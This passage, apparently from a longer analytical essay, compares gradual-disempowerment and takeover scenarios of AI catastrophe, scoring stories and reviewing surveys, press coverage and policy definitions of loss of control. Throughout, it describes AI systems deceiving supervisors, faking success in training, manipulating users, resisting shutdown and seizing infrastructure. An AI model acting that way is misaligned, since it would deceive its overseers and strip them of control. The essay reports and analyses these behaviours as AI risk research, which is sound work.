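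The main result of the comparison is that slow stories don't assume AI improves very quickly, so they need extra assumptions about society. In the brain-in-a-box story, people make one or two bad decisions, and then the AI improves so quickly that nobody has time to respond, so it doesn't matter whether fixes would have worked or whether companies were under pressure to keep going. In a slow story, people have years to respond, so the author has to explain why their response fails.

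The AI can be less capable in the slow stories because people give it control that it would otherwise have to take. A system that starts with nothing but a computer has to outwit or overpower everyone else. By the time the systems in the outer alignment story turn on people, they already run the factories, the drones and much of the financial system.

Clarke and Martin think the most dangerous case is one in which fixes work for a while. If fixes always worked, people could keep correcting systems until they were safe, and if fixes never worked, early systems would keep causing accidents and people might stop building them. But when fixes work for a while, each one encourages people to deploy more systems, until they reach one they can't fix. Clarke and Martin think this is the likely case for outer alignment unless researchers find better methods. A less hopeful possibility, also raised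 in the comments, is that repeated accidents would damage trust and institutions so badly that people became worse at responding.

Clarke and Martin contrast two precedents that bear on how strong the pressure to continue would have to be. Richard Ngo had argued that a slow catastrophe would do unprecedented harm, so efforts to prevent it should get unprecedented support. This makes AI look like nuclear weapons, which countries did not go on using as ordinary weapons of war. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared AI to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about the problem in the 1980s, but emissions have continued.

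The nuclear comparison works best if people have already seen a small version of the disaster, if harm follows quickly from a bad decision, and if everyone knows beforehand that the harm would be catastrophic. Part I meets none of these conditions, because its harms are slow and educated people disagree about whether they are harms. The Production Web fits the climate comparison at first, while the companies are supplying people with plenty of cheap goods. It fits less well once the air and water start to run out, and Critch's story assumes that by then the factories are too well defended for people to stop them, even if they change their minds.

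Knowing which assumptions separate the stories makes it easy to create new ones by changing an assumption. Clarke and Martin combined strong competitive pressure, poor decisions and fixes that hardly work to get "Compounding Disasters", in which AI advisers mislead governments and weapons attack cities until society is too damaged to resist. It resembles the early collapse that Christiano sketched as a variant of his 2021 story. In another new scenario, "Automated War", AI systems serve their own countries faithfully but misjudge one another and commit themselves to destructive wars.

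### Where the first story was thin

Clarke and Martin's comparison gives some evidence about vagueness, though they weren't trying to measure it. They find few specific decisions in Part I that anyone has to get wrong. The story requires people to develop powerful AI, automate heavily and respond poorly to warning signs. Their entry for takeover capabilities is "irrelevant", because people lose control without a takeover.

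The outer alignment story requires almost the same decisions, but different events happen between them: small disasters that the public hears about, repairs that work for a time, and a physical seizure of the sensors, for which the systems would need skills such as hacking and possibly control of drones. A critic can ask whether those skills would be enough, or why nobody drew the right conclusion from the frauds, but has much less to ask about in Part I.

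The comparison also revealed a disagreement that loose narratives would have hidden. In their first post, Clarke and Martin write that competitive pressure probably has to be somewhat higher in the outer alignment story than in Part I, because people continue despite more accidents. In their second, they write that the pressure is weaker in the outer alignment story, because people cooperate much more on repairs.

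Christiano's text suggests that they were describing two different pressures. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the fear of military irrelevance makes the pressure to deploy very strong. But the pressure to skip repairs is weak, because the safety rules hardly reduce American competitiveness. AI systems can predict whether a proposed rule would reduce it, and people strongly prefer the rules that don't. Such a society would accept any safety measure that didn't make it less competitive, and the story depends on there being some danger that could be removed only by measures that did.

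### Scores on the five questions

Clarke and Martin's variables show what each story assumes, but a story can fit clearly into their scheme and still not explain how one event leads to the next. The five questions test for that explanation more directly. In the table, 0 means no answer, 1 means a partial answer, and 2 means an answer specific enough for a critic to dispute a particular step. The scores cover the original works, not their authors' later comments, and only the slow versions of the Production Web.

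| Question | Part I (2019) | Outer alignment story (2021) | Production Web (2021) | *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong in training? | **1.** Names the proxies, but says little about what the systems learn | **2.** Systems learn to look good in hindsight, and repairs leave that aim in place | **1.** Training tunes companies for productivity, but nobody chooses or checks the aim | **0.** Describes no failure in training, since the argument isn't meant to need one |
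| Why does deployment continue? | **1.** States that slow down fall behind, with no detail | **1.** Military rivalry, but states that sign other treaties never try one to slow down | **2.** Managers, customers and lenient countries all gain, and those who refuse lose | **2.** Gives separate incentives for companies, states and individuals |
| Why can't people undo it? | **1.** Many systems oppose repair, by unstated means | **2.** Systems hold the sensors and data centres, and stop or kill anyone who intervenes | **1.** People depend on well-defended factories, but it is unclear how these got their defences | **1.** Weakness spreads between institutions, but with no known point of no return |
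| What happens to people? | **1.** They lose influence, and may or may not survive | **1.** They are dead or powerless | **2.** They die out as farmland, water and oxygen run short | **1.** Anything from comfort to destitution |
| When, and with what signs? | **0.** No dates, and prosperity fits success as well as failure | **1.** A range of 3 to 30 years and an order of events, but no starting date | **1.** Automated companies trade more with each other, but only "someday" | **1.** Proposes measurements, but no dates or danger levels |
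| **Total** | **4** | **7** | **7** | **5** |

Another reader could reasonably move several of these scores by a point, and the totals treat all five questions as equally important, so the gap between 7 and 5 doesn't mean much. Part I's low total is more reliable, because Part I doesn't get a 2 on any question.

*Gradual Disempowerment* scores zero out of two on a question that Kulveit and colleagues think they can skip. If they are right, the zero is not a flaw, and the stories should be compared on the other four questions, where *Gradual Disempowerment* and the outer alignment story each score 5, the Production Web scores 6, and Part I scores 3. If Davidson is right that the argument must assume misaligned AI to conclude that humans as a whole lose power, the zero reflects a gap in the argument.

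Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible fates for people, relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the world. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, while the cultures are marginal in the countries around them. In the absolute kind, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, or the economy stops maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive. They don't say which would happen or what would decide it, so the paper gets 1 point, even though it is much more detailed than Christiano's "dead or totally disempowered".

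The paper's answer about early signs is also partial. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to record AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money the systems spend unsupervised, and how complicated laws become, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. But they leave the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened to future research, so a government could collect all these figures and still not know what levels should worry it.

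Critch has since supplied the dates that his 2021 story lacked. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. Those dates would raise the Production Web's score on the last question if they were part of the original story.

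### Did the stories gain detail by becoming takeover stories?

Part I, the vaguest of the four stories, has no seizure of power, while Christiano's more detailed second attempt ends with machines destroying cameras and killing people. This contrast might suggest that a gradual story can become concrete only by turning into a takeover story.

One way to test this is to delete the takeover from the outer alignment story and score it again. The answer to the third question gets worse, because nothing then prevents people from eventually recovering control. The Ponzi scheme, the dishonest auditors, the repairs, the order of events and the account of what training rewards all stay the same. The story would score about 6, still ahead of Part I, because most of its extra detail comes before the takeover.

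The Production Web is similar. Its best answers are about why companies keep automating and how people die, and neither requires an AI system to plan a coup. But Critch does rely on force at one point in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, again to explain why the loss is permanent. The factories are too well defended for people to shut them down.

The titles of these works are a poor guide to their assumptions. Christiano's later talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* has a title that would also suit Bostrom's story, but it describes an economy of many AI systems, as Christiano's earlier stories did. In this world, people no longer understand how things get done and trust AI to make decisions for them, which Christiano said isn't inherently bad. He thought that a single AI scheming to outmanoeuvre a human world was possible, but he didn't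 consider it the most likely source of risk.

The sensory window may better explain why the more detailed stories also tend to include a takeover. If the window is wide, AI systems avoid nearly everything people would notice, so a narrator has few incidents to describe. If it is narrower, there are frauds, investigations and repairs, and the systems can also seize control sooner. Both the incidents and the takeover would then result from worse misalignment. Part I is vague partly because Christiano wrote too little about its mechanism, but even a fuller version would have few visible events before the end.

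*Gradual Disempowerment* is the clearest counterexample to the takeover hypothesis. Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano's post and the production web as earlier work, and they add a great deal of detail without adding a power grab. In their account, people and institutions following their own incentives are enough to cause the failure, and the AI systems needn't act deliberately. If all the systems have acceptable goals, the outcome isn't a takeover even by Clarke and Martin's broad definition. The paper is specific without dramatic incidents because the added detail is about causes, such as payroll taxes, oil states and the disadvantages of refusing to use AI.

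It is a weaker counterexample on the third question, where a takeover would help most. Even Davidson's more detailed version, in which nobody seizes power, has to assume AI systems that mostly work for themselves.

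## How gradual and takeover stories were received

Part I of *What failure looks like* scored worse on the five questions than the later stories, but people did not necessarily believe it less. The best early evidence of what people believed comes from a survey that Clarke ran in August 2020 with Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett. They wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. At the time, Part I was a few paragraphs and a long comment thread, while Bostrom had written a whole book about the takeover story.

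### Similar odds for every story

The survey's respondents were asked to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two more scenarios came from Parts I and II of Christiano's post, one from each. The other two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war that AI had made worse. Respondents could also give some probability to "other scenarios".

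The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and for "other scenarios" it was 20 percent. But respondents disagreed a lot. At least one respondent gave each scenario 70 percent or more, and 96 percent of respondents gave at least one scenario 10 percent or less. They were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the kind of certainty people have about a fair die).

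Scott Alexander wrote in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the result surprised him. He had expected war and misuse to rank above superintelligence, because people could cause a disaster with AI before the stranger scenarios began. He concluded that people in the field had no unified picture of what would go wrong.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett pointed out that respondents found the "Superintelligence" scenario about as likely as the others, even though it had received far more scrutiny. 69 percent of respondents rated it lower than they had in their first year in the field. The researchers warned that this might only mean that other scenarios had gained ground, not that people had stopped believing in sudden takeovers.

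So a lack of detail doesn't seem to have cost Part I much with these readers. The high figure for "other scenarios" also suggests this, because most of the stories that respondents described under that heading had no public write-up at all. (It covered many stories at once, though, so none of them need have been especially popular.)

The survey's wording complicates the comparison. Part I required only that people permanently lose "some influence over the future", which is much milder than world domination and so easier to believe in. But Part I counted only if neither "Superintelligence" nor Part II happened, which would have lowered its share. The survey also asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the median for Part I would leave out anyone who had given up on it because it was too vague to think about.

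Missing details may also have raised Part I's estimate, for the reason Christiano gave when he defended leaving them out, or they may have lowered it. Respondents gave Part I 11 percent, but they might have given it, say, 20 percent if they had understood exactly how it worked. We can't tell from the survey which happened. It also came before the more detailed stories of 2021, so it can't show whether the added detail persuaded anyone. When Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published the results, they wrote that the new stories by Critch and Christiano seemed to have been well received and that they wanted more work of that kind.

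Later evidence about researchers' views is less complete. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with people in the field about how AI could cause an existential disaster. The most common answer was takeover by unaligned AI, but some interviewees rejected the assumptions behind it. Some stressed extreme inequality, collapsing institutions or the gradual disempowerment of humans.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* polled 59 people in February 2026, shortly before they were due to attend a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. They leaned slightly against putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, which surprised the survey's organisers. They could have thought that work on takeover already had enough money, so the result doesn't necessarily show a preference for gradual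 stories. One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, given them memos promoting those ideas, and then polled them. The commenter guessed that the invitees represented about 30 percent of thinking on the subject.

### Vagueness on both sides

A month before the 2020 survey, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview with a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who supported work on AI safety but doubted many of the arguments for it. Garfinkel complained that the classic takeover arguments rely on toy thought experiments and on fuzzy concepts such as "optimisation power", "general intelligence" and "goals". Bostrom's book gave the most complete version of these arguments, but Garfinkel didn't think its length had solved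 the problem.

One argument Garfinkel criticised was that most possible goals would lead a powerful AI to do something terrible, so the AI people build will probably do something terrible. He replied that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. If a plane has 100 windows, only one of about 10³⁰ arrangements has them all closed, but manufacturers choose that one. Predicting what a technology will be like requires looking at the process that produces it, and counting the possible designs may help very little.

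Garfinkel also doubted that one system would suddenly leap ahead of the others. He expected that if AI spread gradually through the economy, people would see small failures before large ones and have better institutions in place by the time they needed them. Gradual spread is roughly the setting of Part I, and it made him more hopeful.

But he was no happier with the newer arguments, many of which came down to a couple of recent blog posts. He disagreed with much of the detailed work by other people, and the ideas he found more appealing hadn't been developed yet. If the case for treating AI as an existential risk had depended only on those posts, he wouldn't have felt comfortable advocating millions of dollars in funding or many career changes.

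This is the clearest sign that vagueness did the newer stories some harm. Richard Ngo had lowered his probability for Part II for a similar reason. Garfinkel, by contrast, still found some of the newer concerns plausible but didn't think they were strong enough to act on. The 2020 survey collected only probabilities, so it would not have detected this kind of harm.

The takeover story may have stayed vague for so long because few people tried to criticise it in detail. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a reply to Garfinkel's 2018 talk, makes this point about arguments for AI risk in general. Well-known sceptics such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the arguments were so obviously wrong that they weren't worth engaging with at length. The reply says that the field had no good critics and needed to clarify its own case.

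Outsiders did complain of vagueness when they were asked to estimate the risk. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at 5 percent or more. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part and later regretted it. He objected that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, and that it wasn't clear what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist. He thought such vague ideas were dangerous because they drew attention away from more urgent problems.

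Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to answer them. He didn't think most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and he wanted funding for people who would. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was still important to know whether most researchers were concerned.

Van Erven's complaint applies to both gradual and takeover stories. The question combined extinction and disempowerment without specifying a cause, so a respondent who answered 5 percent might have been imagining a robot army, a slow economic decline or nothing in particular.

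### One training method, two endings

Two years after calling Christiano's post vague, Ngo tried to give a more concrete account with Chan and Mindermann in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They acknowledge that talk about future systems is inherently vague. To limit the vagueness, they assume that developers build advanced AI by training a large neural network to predict data, then fine-tuning it on a wide range of computer tasks using rewards based on human feedback.

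The paper then explains step by step how this method could produce systems that hide misbehaviour from their supervisors, learn goals that apply far beyond their training tasks, and behave well only until training ends.

Ngo and colleagues support these steps with experiments where they can. In one, people rewarded a simulated robot for grasping a ball with its claw. The robot learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. They also tested GPT-4 with questions about how models like it work, and it answered 85 percent correctly.

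This answers van Erven's question about mechanism, but only for the training stage. Ngo and colleagues write that it is very difficult to predict how superhuman systems would pursue power, but they offer two brief sketches. In one, AI assistants manipulate their users and take on more and more decisions until they effectively run large companies. In the other, AI systems design new weapons and use them to attack or extort people. The first is close to the gradual stories, although its assistants are misaligned and manipulative. The second is an older kind of takeover story. Ngo and colleagues note that many alignment researchers worry mainly about the first sketch.

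So the account of training can be made much more concrete without favouring either ending. A critic who accepted every step up to deployment would still have only a few sentences explaining how people lose their companies or governments.

### A vice-president's reading

Prominent new stories of both kinds appeared in 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment* came out in January. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), followed in April with a takeover scenario that assigned dates to events. Kokotajlo had earlier questioned Christiano closely about his 2021 story, and Alexander had found no unified picture in the 2020 survey.

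*AI 2027* responds to the complaint that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and aims to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. It draws on trends, war games and comments from experts. The scenario was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded and written again. The published version has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". Rodriguez and Cox summarise the story as one in which superintelligent AI leads either to human extinction or to an irreversible concentration of power. They also report that millions of people have read it, including the US vice-president, JD Vance.

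*AI 2027* received press coverage within weeks. In May, Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the New York Times in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, under a heading that gave "total A.I. domination" as the forecast for 2027. Vice-President Vance later told Douthat in an interview that he had read the paper.

According to *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, many people took the scenario as a recommendation, although its authors had said it wasn't one. They also saw it more as a warning about competition with China than about unsafe AI. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Vox had misread Christiano's abstract story, but the detail in *AI 2027* didn't prevent misreadings either, since some readers focused on China and the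 year in the title.

Because the scenario gave dates, its writers could later check its predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published in February 2026, compared the scenario's figures with what had happened and found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised this estimate to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the step from fully automated programming to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for other factors that could slow progress or speed it up.

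These grades do not yet cover whether AI systems would turn on people, the part of the story that makes it a takeover. But they gave readers a reason to keep talking about *AI 2027* a year later. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) followed it in July with a sequel, *AI 2040*, a plan in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. They again wanted to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions such as "doom".

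### The scenario nobody had heard of

*Gradual Disempowerment* had a more academic reception. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. Co-author David Duvenaud wrote an opinion piece for The Guardian based on the paper. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, he presented the danger as subtler and more immediate than the rogue takeovers that companies were trying to prevent.

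The paper filled a gap for people who already worried about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz headed one section of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* "We Finally Have a Good Paper", and wrote that he had been trying to make a version of the argument for some time "with little success".

His relief is some evidence that a fuller account helps, although he was already persuaded. Duvenaud was more modest about how much the paper had settled, and accepted in an interview with Wiblin that research on the subject was still at a "beta" stage.

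The wider press took much longer to notice. On 19 October 2026, about 21 months after the paper came out, CBS News introduced the subject to a general audience in a long-form article headlined *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. The article is weak evidence of popular demand, because the headline reflects only a guess about what readers knew and the reporter was on a fellowship from a nonprofit that funds journalism about AI. Still, the headline suggests that the gradual story was less familiar to the public than the takeover story.

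The next day the technology site Futurism ran its own article, *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026). Its summary describes people handing over more of their thinking and decisions, which is close to the paper, but in its headline AI controls them. Kulveit and colleagues had taken care to show that the failure doesn't need a controller.

### Whose loss of control?

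The scope of the phrase "loss of control" matters a lot to officials because several recent rules and frameworks require AI developers to assess that risk.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, defines loss of control broadly, as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control when getting control back is either extremely costly or impossible. A gradual story could easily fit that definition. But the chapter on loss of control deals only with "active" cases, in which AI systems undermine human control. A footnote mentions "passive" cases, in which people come to rely too much on AI for important decisions.

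That footnote refers readers to a chapter on human autonomy, which partly covers similar scenarios. The evidence there is mostly about individuals. In one clinical study, after several months of working with AI, doctors became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumours without it. This is a small, measured case of the deskilling that Clarke described, but the study doesn't show whether a hospital or government could still manage without its AI systems.

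The active chapter also lists three conditions for AI systems to cause a loss of control: the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so. A gradual story might never meet these conditions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people can lose control even if AI systems have no tendency to undermine it.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the report's definition because it limits attention to catastrophic cases, which need a different kind of emergency response from lesser ones. The paper distinguishes cases where regaining control is impossible from those where it is only very expensive. It allows that the impossible cases may include the complete marginalisation of humanity without extinction, which leaves room for a gradual ending. The word "incident" fits such an ending poorly, though, because it is hard to mount an emergency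 response to small decisions made over thirty years.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control more narrowly, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources. Under this definition, a parliament that could switch off any model but no longer understood enough to know when it should would not have lost control.

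*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes gradual failure in its definition of loss of control, which covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. However, its advice on measuring the risk focuses on the active kind. It recommends making assessments "more concrete" by tracking abilities such as copying oneself without help and resisting shutdown. Researchers can already test for both, but tracking the abilities it lists would not reveal, for example, that a ministry had stopped checking its AI system's recommendations.

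The word "gradual" has also been applied to events that would fit equally well in the early part of a takeover story. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* says that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, across social, economic and decision-making domains, and that policy circles tend to treat it as science fiction. The institute's later *Q&A* (2026) describes a "gradual erosion of human oversight" that is already under way. Its examples are models in research settings that deceive evaluators, modify code to avoid being shut down, or manipulate their operators.

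*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that discussions of loss of control typically concern takeover by capable, misaligned AI, and that many writers never say what control is or what people would lose. It argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. On this account, the official definitions are also vague, and this has mostly favoured the takeover story because readers fill in what is missing with the version they know best.

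### Other reasons for the difference

Takeover stories have been around longer. Bostrom's book came out in 2014, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays are older still, while most of the other scenarios in the 2020 survey had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. This could explain why researchers knew the stories equally well by 2020 while a television network could still present one of them as unknown in 2026. It can't explain the contrast in how the two flagship stories of 2025 were received, because *Gradual Disempowerment* came out about two months before the other.

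Length doesn't explain that contrast either. Bostrom's book gave supporters something to recommend and critics something to quote, which a forum post couldn't do. But *Gradual Disempowerment* is also long and carefully argued. Unlike *AI 2027*, it has no characters or plot.

Having a villain probably matters more than detail. A gradual story can describe payroll taxes and voting rules precisely and still have nobody to blame. A reader can follow a hostile AI through a story, and a journalist can put it in a headline. When a story has no villain, people tend to supply one, as Futurism did, and some of them then lose interest in the part of the argument that doesn't need one.

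Takeover stories also suit the experiments AI researchers already know how to do. A laboratory can test whether a model lies to its evaluators or tries to avoid being shut down, and publish the result the same month. Christiano said in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that if AI systems cheating to get rewards or pretending to be aligned were real problems, there would probably be clear experimental evidence in advance. The predictions of a gradual story without misaligned AI are about institutions, so testing them would take years of data on courts, budgets and elections.

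That difference is easy to confuse with vagueness. A prediction about how governments respond to voters can be exact, but it doesn't give a company's safety team anything to test before releasing a model. The difference also affects policy. The Singapore document includes gradual failure in its definition but then focuses on the kind of failure that can be measured.

The gradual ending may also fail to frighten people who expect it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large company. This person expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently and didn't want that outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying. After only three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo already found this attitude common. Someone who shares it could accept the whole argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* and still work on preventing extinction instead.

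Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, which appeared between the two flagships, is a rough test of whether detail alone can win a gradual story a large audience. It gives years and figures but reached far fewer people than *AI 2027*, which suggests that vagueness is not the main obstacle. The test is only rough because *AI 2027* also had a well-known blogger and a former OpenAI employee among its authors, its own website, and a title with a date less than three years away.

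Vagueness seems to have mattered most to readers like Garfinkel, who took the gradual stories seriously and wanted to know whether they justified spending large amounts of money. Journalists and officials passed over the detailed gradual stories as well as the vague ones, so the lack of a villain and of a quick test explains their reaction better than vagueness does.

### What persuades people

According to a review of earlier research in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), most people worry less about existential risk than about concrete problems such as losing their jobs. The gradual stories begin with job loss, but this does not necessarily mean that public opinion favours them. A person can fear unemployment for ordinary reasons, such as having to pay the rent, without connecting it to whether governments will still need citizens.

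Experts may also be more open to the gradual story than their reaction to takeover stories suggests. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The groups differed over how important AI safety is. Overall, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although many didn't know specific AI safety concepts.

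The takeover story requires AI to be an agent that people can't control. *Gradual Disempowerment* is compatible with the view that AI is a controllable tool, because even a perfectly controllable tool can replace workers, soldiers and officials. Field's survey doesn't show whether the people who saw AI as a tool would have found that argument convincing.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that few studies have measured how people change their minds after hearing a particular argument, and reports one attempt. Researchers surveyed the audience before and after a public book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. They asked how large people thought the risk was, how confident they were, and how high a priority it should be. They also checked whether the answers shifted differently among people who already knew the subject.

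A design like this can show that an evening of argument changes opinions, but not which story changed them, because everyone attended the same event and there was no comparison audience. People who go to a book talk are also likely to be more interested in the subject than average.

Researchers could separate vagueness from the other explanations by comparing four texts of equal length. Two would tell a gradual story and two a takeover story, and only one of each pair would explain the mechanism. All four would have the same ending and the same supposed author, and readers would be assigned to them at random. If vagueness is the main problem, explaining the mechanism should make the gradual story more convincing and remove most of the difference between the two kinds of story. If having a villain matters more, the detailed takeover story should still be much more convincing than the detailed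 gradual one.

Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 30 percent of readers find the vague gradual story convincing and 35 percent find the detailed one convincing. Researchers would need about 1,400 readers for each text to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. To detect whether detail helps the gradual story five percentage points more than it helps the takeover story, they would need about twice as many readers per text, or about 11,000 across the four texts.

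They should also ask each reader to retell the story afterwards. Some who found the gradual version convincing might remember an AI that wanted to be in charge.
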